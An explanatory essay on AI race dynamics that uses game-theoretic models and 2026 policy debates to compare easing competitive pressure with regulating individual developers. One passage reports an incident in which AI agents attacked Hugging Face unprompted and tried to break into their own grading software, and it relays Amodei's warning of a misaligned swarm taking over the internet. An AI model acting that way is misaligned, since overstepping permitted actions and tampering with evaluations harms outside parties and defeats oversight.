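# Reducing Competitive Pressure or Regulating Individual Developers: Two Approaches to Unsafe AI Development

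## The AI race and the two kinds of policy

In an AI race, companies or countries compete to build more capable AI systems first. Some heads of the leading companies publicly warn that the technology is dangerous while investing billions of dollars in building it. This worries many researchers, but they disagree about the remedy. Some want governments and companies to reduce competitive pressure so that a developer can slow down without losing its place. Others want the law to limit the risk each developer may take, whatever its rivals are doing.

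The dispute sharpened in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). Over 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back international work on the tools for pacing. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the leading firms. Judging either side requires knowing why companies that say they want to slow down do not simply do so.

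### Why a careful developer cuts corners

Developing AI cautiously takes time and money. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) write that it involves testing, curating data, studying a system's likely social effects, and being willing to delay a release or abandon a project. Developers could use the same staff and money to move faster. Formal models of the race usually reduce the decision to two choices, Safe (slower development with precautions) and Unsafe (faster development without them).

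The delay matters when arriving second is much worse than arriving first, as it often is. The first company can patent its methods or keep them secret, win customers who will later find it costly to switch, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers. Askell and colleagues note that latecomers have advantages too, since they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes in the market. Their argument therefore applies only where being first brings at least a moderate advantage. It also covers races with no end point, because companies competing merely to stay ahead have the same reason to hurry, especially when the gap between them is small.

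A developer's risk is private if only the developer would bear the loss, and shared if rivals or the public would bear it too. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 Volkswagen recall over a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. A company motivated by profit will spend too little on preventing shared harm unless the law or its customers make it pay. Even the law may not be enough for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay out more than it has.

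When one company cuts its safety work to move faster, it improves its own expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut as well. The term "race dynamics" describes how each developer's speed and caution depend on what its rivals do, or what it expects them to do. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn modelled these dynamics, and the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* summarises their work. In some circumstances, the firms in their model keep racing towards artificial general intelligence (a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks) even when the expected value of getting there is negative, because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

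Caring about safety does not always make a developer more careful. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* presents a two-player model in which a developer has more reason to cut corners the more it would lose if its rival won. A company has little reason to gamble if it thinks its rival's system would be almost as good for the world as its own, but a strong reason if it is convinced that nobody else can be trusted.

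Competition does not always erode safety. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but Askell and colleagues think they do not abandon safety because regulation, liability and customers together make failures expensive. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that safety in AI is hard to separate from product quality, so fierce competition should increase spending on preventing many kinds of accident. For example, an assistant that deletes its users' files will lose users. The worry is about safety work that does not help sell a product, much of which concerns catastrophic risk to outsiders.

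### How strong the pressure is

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, defines competitive pressure as how much a developer's chance of winning changes with a little more effort or speed, assuming its rivals' investment stays fixed. If the developer's chance of winning is plotted against its own investment, competitive pressure is the slope of the curve.

The slope is flat if the outcome is a lottery that effort cannot influence, and nearly flat for a developer so far ahead or behind that a little more effort makes almost no difference. It is steep when rivals are closely matched. If the chance of winning, *P*, follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve, the slope is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*). That product is 0.25 at even odds and 0.0475 for a leader with a 95 per cent chance, so an extra month of work raises the leader's chance by about a fifth as much as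 it would at even odds. Askell and colleagues use a different argument but also conclude that close frontrunners make cooperation harder, because each has more to gain from being less careful while the other stays careful.

Dafoe also holds that competitive pressure can produce recklessness even when the racers bear all the risk themselves. He compares the race to an auction in which even the losers pay their bids, so bidders waste money although nobody outside the auction suffers. One objection is that the recklessness comes from harm to third parties rather than from competition, since buyers of cars and baby products will pay for safety and competing firms then supply it. Both mechanisms can operate at once, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates them in a formal model. It splits the "racing hurdle" into discounting (the preference for earlier gains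 over later ones), the hazard that a firm imposes on others, and the contest itself. A policy that makes firms pay for the damage they do to others addresses the hazard but does not remove the contest for first place.

### Two games that look alike

A small table with invented numbers shows why the remedy depends on the details. Two developers each choose Safe or Unsafe. The first number in each cell is developer A's payoff and the second is developer B's. Both take into account the chance of disaster.

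| | B chooses Safe | B chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses Safe** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A chooses Unsafe** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B chooses Safe, A gets 8 from Unsafe and 6 from Safe. If B chooses Unsafe, A gets 3 from Unsafe and 1 from Safe. So Unsafe is better for A whatever B does. The same is true for B, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which both choose Unsafe and get 3 each, although they would each get 6 if both chose Safe.

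The preferences change if the 8 becomes a 5 for both developers, perhaps because customers avoid a company that wins recklessly or because the winner would itself suffer in the disaster it made more likely. A now prefers Safe if B is Safe, since 6 is more than 5, but still prefers Unsafe if B is Unsafe. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. In an equilibrium, no player gains by changing only its own strategy. This game has two equilibria in which each developer makes a definite choice, one where both choose Safe and one where both choose Unsafe. Which one the developers reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

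A's best choice depends on how likely B is to be Safe in the assurance game, but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B being Safe. In both games, Safe is worth 1 + 5*p* to A. In the assurance game, Unsafe is worth 3 + 2*p*, so A should choose Safe if *p* is above two thirds. In the prisoner's dilemma, Unsafe is worth 3 + 5*p*, which is always 2 more than Safe, so A should choose Unsafe even if certain that B will be Safe.

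An assurance game, or stag hunt, therefore calls for trust and information. If inspections that both sides accept raise *p* from a half to four fifths, Safe becomes the better choice without any fines. Protecting a developer that turns out to have been careful alone also helps. Raising its payoff from 1 to 2 lowers the confidence it needs from two thirds to a half. A prisoner's dilemma calls for changed payoffs. In the table, a penalty of more than 2 on every Unsafe choice makes Safe the better option whatever the rival does. More generally, Askell and colleagues list five factors that favour cooperation: more trust, a larger gain when both cooperate, a smaller loss for whoever cooperates alone, a smaller gain for whoever defects alone, and a worse result when both defect. They note that any change that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, but a change that solves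 the stag hunt may not solve the prisoner's dilemma.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI models on game-theoretic scenarios, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute that the race between states is a prisoner's dilemma. They start from the payoffs assumed by those who favour racing, in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, a lone racer gets 4 and its rival 0, and a joint race gives each side 2. They then lower the value of a joint race to 1, because of catastrophic risk, and the lone racer's payoff to 3, because they doubt that winning would bring lasting dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

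That is right only in the strict sense. On their revised numbers, a state gets 3 whether it races or holds back if its rival holds back, but if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Any doubt about the rival therefore still favours racing. Their case also needs their further argument that a state that races makes its rival more likely to race, so it cannot treat the rival's choice as given. They also warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order.

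Companies also face the same choice repeatedly, and the prospect of retaliation can make a repeated prisoner's dilemma behave more like a stag hunt. The risk of disaster can have the same effect. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that keep adjusting their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If capabilities advance faster than safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. When that risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt. At high risk, only pacing is an equilibrium. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is may therefore also disagree, without noticing it, about which game the companies are playing.

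### Sorting the instruments

Coordination measures change how developers act towards each other through agreements, joint commitments, shared information and mutual monitoring. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, by Bova, Müller and Harack, examines one example. Under a Windfall Clause, developers commit in advance to donate a large part of any extremely large profits, which reduces what they gain from winning the race and so their reason to rush. The difficulty is that companies need a reason to sign and grounds to believe that the others will pay.

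Developer-level regulation uses safety duties, audits, licences, fines or liability to limit the risk that a single developer takes or to put a price on it. For example, a rule that makes a developer compensate outsiders for damage turns some of the shared risk into private risk, which gives the developer its own reason to be careful.

A rough way to tell the two kinds of policy apart is to consider a developer with no competitors. Liability, which regulates individual developers, would still change its behaviour, but a promise to match rivals' caution, which works by reducing competitive pressure, would have no effect.

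The two approaches overlap, however, because a rule that binds every competitor also coordinates them. A fine of 3 on Unsafe makes A careful, and A can expect B to be careful too, since B faces the same fine. In the University of Chicago account, Bueno de Mesquita explains that companies sometimes ask for regulation because common constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. Advocates of regulating each developer base much of their case on such shared minimum standards.

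Other arrangements deliberately combine both kinds of policy. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, one expert proposes that developers form a mutual insurance company, use it to police each other and set minimum standards for the industry. The US nuclear industry has a similar body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Askell and colleagues report that observers rate it above Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, and suggest that this may be because a government regulator backs it with real sanctions. A few policies fit neither category well. Limiting the number of competitors, or funding a public AI project that puts safety first, changes the race without an agreement between companies or a rule on how much risk each may take.

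### Cause, leverage and feasibility

People arguing about the two kinds of policy often conflate three questions: what causes unsafe development, which policy would change it most, and which policy is available.

Dafoe, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts accidents and misuse, where some person or group could have prevented the harm, with structural risks, where it is hard to find any single agent whose behaviour one could change. He compares structural risks to the effects of the combustion engine, from urban sprawl to climate change. Competition looks like the cause of unsafe AI development when one takes the structural view, rather than looking for a careless company that could have prevented the harm. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, list both race dynamics and corporate indifference among the factors that make every AI risk worse. Corporate indifference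 means that companies accept known risks when profits are at stake, which they can do even without competitors.

Even if we knew what causes unsafe development, we would still need to work out which policy would prevent it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, rivalry causes the bad outcome, but a fine on each developer prevents it and better communication does not. Similarly, drug companies still race to market, but safety rules changed what they may do along the way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recommend reducing competitive pressure "rather than only individual risk". Their experiment varied private risk but held the structure of the competition fixed, so it did not directly test that recommendation.

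The most effective policy may also be infeasible. A fine works only if a regulator can tell Safe from Unsafe, and in 2019 Askell and colleagues judged that companies and regulators had an extremely limited ability to measure the harm a particular system might do. They added that developers can often move abroad to escape a national rule. An agreement works only if rivals can check on each other, and if the rivals are companies, competition law must also allow the agreement.

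## The case for easing competitive pressure

A company loses more by testing a model for three more months if a rival is about to release a similar one than if no competitor is close behind. People who want policy to ease competitive pressure start from this difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same point about testing, and adds that governments face a similar choice when they think other countries are taking fewer precautions.

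Knowing about the danger does not make it easier for a developer to be cautious. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers intend) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported this less than a week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a large advance on its earlier models. Those who blame competition do not find this surprising, because a company that stops alone loses its place and the danger remains if its rivals carry on. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) extends this reasoning to governments, whose officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind a rival.

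Remarks by people inside the companies are weak evidence for this, because a company that only wanted the revenue would also prefer to blame the race. Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment tests the effect of rivalry more directly.

Advocates argue that regulating one developer's risks leaves its motive to rush in place. A company will run a test if a rule requires it, but it still gains by rushing whatever the rule does not cover. It also has a reason to fight the rule. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* thinks race dynamics contribute directly to lobbying for deregulation. The advocates' case is weakened by the fact that a large enough penalty can outweigh a motive without removing it. Still, rules on individual developers are under constant competitive pressure, and they would be easier to enforce if there were less of it.

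### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues argue that the race may be a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all cooperated but each expects to gain by defecting. By cooperating they mean only that a company keeps its investment in responsible development at an acceptable level while competing over everything else. They do not think cooperation between companies is always good, since sellers in a price war would all gain by cooperating at their customers' expense. But when companies compete by neglecting safety, the public is among those who lose.

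Let *a* be a company's payoff if it and its rival both cooperate, *b* its payoff if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects alone, and *d* if both defect. If the company thinks its rival will cooperate with probability *p*, it should cooperate when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

In the assurance game above, these payoffs were 6, 1, 5 and 3, so the company had to be at least two thirds confident in its rival. In general, when *a* is larger than *c* and *d* is larger than *b*, the minimum confidence the company needs is (*d* − *b*) / [(*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*)]. The five factors that Askell and colleagues list correspond to the five terms. The table pairs each factor with policies that would strengthen it, based partly on their suggestions.

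| Condition | What has to change | Policies that would help |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* rises | Outside evaluators inside each company; published reasons for release decisions |
| Shared upside | *a* rises | Joint projects whose benefits go to every careful developer |
| Low exposure | *b* rises | Shared safety tools that make caution cheaper; early access to new computing power for careful developers |
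| Low advantage | *c* falls | Agreements to share the winner's gains; fines for cutting safety work |
| Shared downside | *d* falls | Better evidence about the dangers of a joint race; liability for the harm |

In the assurance game, improving any one of the four payoffs by one point in the direction that favors cooperation lowers the confidence a company must have in the other's cooperation from two thirds to a half. Trust doesn't change this threshold, but it makes a company more likely to reach it.

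Trust between companies can also reinforce itself. If one company visibly trusts another more, the other has reason to trust it in return, and distrust spreads in the same way. Askell and colleagues therefore see some value in forgiving an apparent breach, which may have been a mistake. They also suggest that companies open up to scrutiny in stages, so that no company gains much by defecting at any one stage. Lawfare quotes a leading developer saying that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, but such a promise means little until someone can verify what the others are doing.

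Joint work on safety mainly reduces what a company loses if it is careful and its rivals are not. If companies solve a technical problem together and all of them can use the solution, being careful takes each of them less time. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) proposes joint safety testing, shared information and pooled resources, but warns that companies may avoid all of these for fear of antitrust law.

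The effect of sharing the winner's gains is easiest to see in an older race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which Bova and colleagues restate. The winner gets 1, every other firm gets 1 − *e*, and everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. The number *e* measures how much a firm minds losing. If *n* equally placed firms race and *S* is the probability of avoiding disaster, each firm's expected payoff is

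*S* × [1/*n* + (*n* − 1)(1 − *e*)/*n*].

When *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, and each of five firms expects a fifth of *S*. When *e* is 0, the expression reduces to *S*. A firm then cares only about avoiding disaster and has no reason to give up safety for a better chance of winning. An agreement that gives the losers part of the gains moves *e* towards 0.

The effect of shared downside depends on how large companies believe the risk is. A company that thinks the risk is small sees little to lose if everyone races. A more worried competitor knows this, expects that company to defect, and becomes less willing to cooperate. Disagreement about the size of the risk can therefore prevent cooperation even among companies that would all prefer to be careful.

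Askell and colleagues acknowledge that real companies do not face a simple choice between cooperating and defecting. Companies can invest more or less in safety, neglect it unintentionally, and may disagree about what an agreement requires. Very rapid progress would also make the race more like a single game than a repeated one, leaving less time to build trust or retaliate. Askell and colleagues treat regulation as compatible with coordination, since fines and liability are among the things that make defecting less attractive. They argue for reducing the pressure to defect by whatever means work, including rules on individual developers.

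### Why more competitors can mean less safety

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, ask how industry structure affects the danger. In their model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed makes the firm more likely to reach artificial general intelligence first, while safety spending reduces the risk of doom but slows the firm down.

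A firm that fears catastrophe may still race, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the system has a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster, whoever builds it, and that each of two firms would lose 100 in a disaster. Winning without a disaster is worth 60. A firm that stays out while its rival builds expects to lose 40. If it joins the race with an even chance of winning, it expects to lose only 22, so it joins. But if its rival stayed out, the firm would expect to lose 4 by building alone and nothing by staying out too. It therefore races only because its rival does, even though it would prefer that nobody built the system.

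That is an assurance game, so each firm would stop if it had good reason to believe that the other had stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a similar result in a model where the risk grows as firms advance. When the risk is high relative to profits, firms prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. But if they cannot monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each firm holds out in the hope that the others will give up first.

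Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, the firms spend more of it on speed and less on safety, which increases the risk of doom when artificial general intelligence arrives. A much simpler model than theirs suggests why. Suppose a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total spending on speed. Against one equal rival, spending 1 per cent more on speed improves a firm's chance by about 0.5 per cent. Against four equal rivals, it improves the firm's chance by about 0.8 per cent, because the gain comes out of its rivals' chances, and four rivals together have a larger share of the total than one does. If we also assume that a system's chance of being safe is proportional to its builder's safety spending, and that a firm would lose as much from a disaster as it would gain from winning, two firms would each put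 20 per cent of their resources into speed, while five firms would each put in about 29 per cent.

Dividing the industry among more firms also divides the safety work. In the sketch, each firm spends 40 per cent of the industry's pool on making its own system safe when there are two firms, but only 14 per cent when there are five. Sharing research would recover some of that loss without a merger.

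The result depends on the pool of resources staying fixed. In practice, a new company usually brings new investors, so the industry's total resources grow with the number of competitors. In the paper's model, more resources per firm always bring forward the expected arrival of artificial general intelligence, but whether they raise or lower the risk of doom depends on a critical market size. Below that size, a firm's expected payoff from reaching artificial general intelligence is positive, and above it the payoff is negative, although firms race anyway. A limit on computing power could therefore help in one market and do harm in another. The paper claims only that consolidation, limits on resources, commitment devices and a cautious public developer can each improve welfare "in some environments".

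The value of commitment devices may also explain why some companies ask for regulation, since a rule that binds every firm lets each one be careful without falling behind. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* finds a similar effect in a model where one company builds a general-purpose system and another adapts it for a particular use. Suitable safety standards on both companies can leave both better off by committing each to a level of care that neither could credibly promise alone. But weak standards on the company that adapts the system can make the final product less safe.

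A less charitable explanation is that the leading companies want to shut out competitors. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that only rich companies could afford the independent tests that Amodei wants, and that restrictions on open-source models would drive smaller firms out of the market. Both explanations can be true of the same rule, but looking at whom it would constrain helps tell them apart. A limit on how fast the most capable systems may advance mainly constrains the leaders, whereas a fixed testing cost is hardest on small firms. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, having fewer competitors can be an advantage, so someone who accepts the model could agree with the critics that a rule would drive out smaller firms and still support it.

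### What people inside the companies ask for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July by employees of leading AI companies, gives the shortest version of the case. At one count it had 1,171 signatories, including Amodei, Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI. It argues that the companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. It says that society may need the option of buying time, but that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow all frontier development at once.

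The statement's only request is for the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, and it includes no call to slow down now. Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and called for a coordinated slowdown. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, valued the statement partly because it helps create common knowledge of the concern, so that people in each company know their counterparts elsewhere share it and know that the others know this too. He also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government became involved.

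In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for concluding that investing in safety is not enough and that progress itself must slow. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second is an incident at OpenAI that alarmed him, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to and tried to break into the software that graded their performance. He worries that within six to twelve months, a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is his own judgement, based on the pace of progress rather than a test of such a swarm.

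He says he did not support a slowdown in 2023 because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Researchers would have learned little about those dangers by studying those models for longer. Current models can do both, and he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. The benefit depends on companies using the time for safety research.

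Amodei's plan has three parts:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
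3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying that the other side complies.

Any agreement about speed depends on trust, which the evaluators provide. The agreement reduces what a careful company loses and what a reckless one gains. Amodei also wants laws, but in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argues that legislation takes time and that companies should set standards together in the meantime.

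Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, without waiting for others, but did not commit to slowing down. His argument predicts this, since a company that accepts evaluators loses little ground in the race, while one that slows down alone could lose a lot. A company that wanted to look responsible without giving up much would do the same, so the commitment is weak evidence about which description fits.

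By November, Amodei was combining coordination with rules on individual developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation built on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing.

### A leader with no close rival

Competition is only part of the problem, so a monopoly would not solve it. Askell and colleagues note that a front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows, but they add that a company able to keep out all future competitors would probably have weaker market incentives to be responsible. Customers who dislike its products would have nowhere else to go.

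The invented numbers above illustrate how much recklessness might remain after a race ends. A firm with no rival builds the system if the risk of disaster is below 37.5 per cent. If the disaster would also inflict a loss of 900 on outsiders, who would gain nothing from success, the break-even point for the firm and outsiders combined is below 6 per cent. A firm in a race would build at almost any level of risk, because its rival would build the system anyway. Ending the race would stop the firm from taking risks above 37.5 per cent, but it would still take those between 6 and 37.5 per cent because other people would bear most of the loss.

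*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reaches a similar conclusion more formally. It divides the racing hurdle into the contest, discounting and the hazard to others, and a monopoly removes only the contest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also treats competition and market failure separately, since companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, however many competitors they have.

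Advocates of pacing can reply that they want several companies to slow down together, and that none of them has to dominate. But an agreement that slows everyone equally also tends to preserve companies' relative positions, which benefits whoever is ahead. Amodei cites as an advantage that coordinated pacing would give companies time without their losing their commercial position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing it. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, and this objection would apply even if Amodei's concern were entirely sincere.

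Leading the race in order to improve it can also speed it up. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which a responsible company attracts the best staff and others copy its practices to compete for them. In the November essay he concedes that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead accelerates the whole field. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He considers this a bad trade-off because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

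Some of the advocates' proposals would still help if one company dominated. An evaluator inside the company could still find out that it was taking a 30 per cent risk. But with no competitors to respond to the finding, someone else would need the power to make the company stop.

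## The case for regulating each developer's risk

Usually only a government can make a company stop developing AI unsafely. Supporters of developer-level regulation want governments to have that power whether or not the company is in a race. A company with no competitors could still leave ordinary people to bear the harm its AI causes. When Governor JB Pritzker signed an AI safety law in Illinois in July 2026, he warned against letting a few companies "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people", the Daily Herald reported.

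### Harm to outsiders

Suppose a developer can spend $20 million on a precaution that reduces the chance of an accident causing $1 billion of damage by five percentage points. The precaution prevents $50 million of expected damage, so it is worth taking. But a developer that expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage would save only $5 million, so it will decline the precaution. The developer has no rival in this example, so easing competitive pressure would not change its decision. Making it pay for all the damage or legally requiring the precaution would.

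Customers give developers some reason to make their products safe by avoiding those that harm them, but this pressure doesn't address dangers that arise before a product goes on sale. AI developers use powerful models internally, sometimes to help build the next ones, and a model could escape its developer's control at that stage. This is one reason the new laws in Illinois and New York require large developers to plan for the risks of internal use as well as release.

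The argument also explains why many supporters want duties that apply before an accident as well as compensation afterwards. A company that could not pay for a disaster is in the same position as the developer that declined the precaution, no matter how strict the liability is.

### A duty that needs no trust

An agreement binds only the companies that join it, and it lasts only while they believe the others are keeping to it. A legal duty binds even a company that distrusts its rivals or thinks the danger is exaggerated. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a large enough fine made Safe the better choice whatever the other developer did, so neither had to predict the other's choice.

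New York's legislators gave a similar reason for acting. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* acknowledges in its findings that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but adds that not all developers provide consistent and sufficient information. A law also covers newcomers automatically, whereas the members of a voluntary agreement would have to persuade each one to join. In Illinois, for example, a company that grows large enough to qualify must hire an outside auditor within 90 days or by January 2028, whichever is later.

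The law can also protect people who know what a developer is doing. Illinois bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities, and it requires large developers to let these employees raise concerns anonymously. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Developers still have to trust the regulator to catch their rivals' violations. A company that expects the regulator to miss them has almost as much reason to cut corners as it had before the law.

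### A common floor

A common floor is a minimum safety duty that binds all competitors at once, so that none falls behind by meeting it. For example, if a law makes two equally advanced developers test their next models for three months longer, both release three months later and neither gains a lead. A developer that did the extra testing alone would have fallen three months behind. Supporters conclude that regulation can achieve what a pacing agreement is meant to achieve, with penalties for anyone who cheats.

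This works only if the floor covers every company that could plausibly win and limits the things companies sacrifice to win. If a law requires more testing but doesn't limit speed, developers may test more and also race harder. The value of a floor therefore depends on how much a company loses by waiting alone and on what the floor restricts.

### Splitting the incentive to hurry

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 preprint by the economist Li Gan, uses a numerical model to address both questions. In the model, three developers each choose what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer also devotes 5 per cent of its computing power to safety research, and what it learns makes every later stage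 less dangerous. A slower developer knows more about safety when it reaches each stage, but is exposed for longer to the dangers of the systems it already has. With the numbers Gan uses, the extra knowledge reduces risk more than the longer exposure increases it.

Each developer tries to maximise

*S* × *D* × (*B* + *p*Π).

*S* is the probability that no developer causes a catastrophe, since a catastrophe at one would wipe out all three. *D* discounts later gains by 0.25 per cent a month. *B* is what every developer keeps if there is no catastrophe, Π is an extra prize for the commercial winner, and *p* is the developer's chance of winning it, which depends only on who is ahead and by how much. A one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5, but if all three slow down equally, each still has a one-third chance.

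Four of the model's inputs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, three companies race, and the race takes 18 months at full speed. It has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, or about 40 per cent if the government caps the risk each company may take. Gan assumes most of the other inputs himself, including that developers at full speed spend half their computing power on capabilities and that the prize makes up half of what the three companies together stand to gain. He then sets the strength of the contest so that racing developers in the model spend that half on capabilities. None of these numbers was measured from real companies.

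Let *V* be the percentage by which the chance of avoiding a catastrophe would rise if all three developers took a month longer. At full speed *V* is 8.3 per cent, so the extra month would raise that chance from 25 to about 27 per cent. A developer that waits alone gets only a third of this benefit, because the other two are still racing. The delay reduces its expected payoff by 0.25 per cent, and its worse odds of winning reduce it by another 2.5 per cent. It therefore waits only if a third of *V* is more than 2.75 per cent, so *V* must be above about 8.3 per cent.

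If a common rule makes all three developers wait a month, each gets the whole benefit and nobody's odds change. Each developer loses only 0.25 per cent, an eleventh of what it would lose by waiting alone.

The preprint calls the minimum value of *V* at which a developer will wait the "racing hurdle". With *N* developers, a monthly discount rate *r*, a contest of strength κ and a prize that makes up a share π of the total, the hurdle is

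*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Of the 8.3 per cent, discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points, each developer's disregard for its rivals' losses for 0.50, and the contest for 7.5. The table shows what happens when developers count their rivals' losses, when the contest disappears, and when both changes happen together, which has the same effect as a common rule on speed. The last column covers a race with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, and its two middle figures are calculated from the percentages in the preprint.

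| What each developer takes into account | It waits if *V* is above (75% scenario) | Chance of catastrophe (75% scenario) | Chance of catastrophe (25% scenario) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contest and its own losses | 8.3% | 75% | 25% |
| The contest, its own losses and its rivals' losses | 2.75% | 33% | about 8% |
| Its own losses, with no contest | 0.75% | 12% | about 10% |
| Its own and its rivals' losses, with no contest | 0.25% | 6% | 4% |

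### Which side the numbers help

In the 75 per cent scenario, ending the contest cuts the chance of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, to 12 per cent, while a common rule would cut it by 69 points. This result gives the strongest support to the view that competition is to blame. Adding competitors also raises the risk, from 53 per cent with two developers to 81 per cent with four.

Making each developer count its rivals' losses, roughly as liability towards the other companies would, cuts the risk by 42 points, from 75 to 33 per cent, while the contest continues. Also ending the contest would bring the total reduction to 69 points. Ending the contest accounts for 91 per cent of that total if it is done first, 39 per cent if it is done second, and 65 per cent on average. The order matters because competition and disregard for rivals' losses amplify each other. A developer that ignores two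 thirds of the harm it does will take larger risks for the same prize.

In the 25 per cent scenario, counting rivals' losses does slightly more good than ending the contest, and the contest's average share falls to 44 per cent. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 per cent, impatience and disregard for rivals' losses are enough to explain, in the model, why developers spend half their computing power on capabilities, even without a contest. The preprint cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 per cent. The researchers were not asked about a race as fast as this one, but a developer that shared their view would have little reason to slow down even without competition.

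The large share attributed to competition is also less informative than it looks, because Gan infers the strength of competition from the assumed speed rather than observing it. Anything else that makes developers hurry, such as overconfidence about safety, would therefore count as competition.

The first argument for regulation is about harm to the public, which these figures leave out. The preprint's "hazard externality" covers only what the developers lose through each other's accidents, and its common rule is the one best for the three companies together. Suppose a law could also make each developer count public losses nine times as large as the three companies' combined losses. The same calculation then gives a hurdle of about 0.28 per cent, nearly as low as under a common rule, even though competition is as strong as before. So, in principle, a high enough price on risk can outweigh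 competition. In practice, no company could pay that price after a catastrophe, so the government would have to impose it beforehand.

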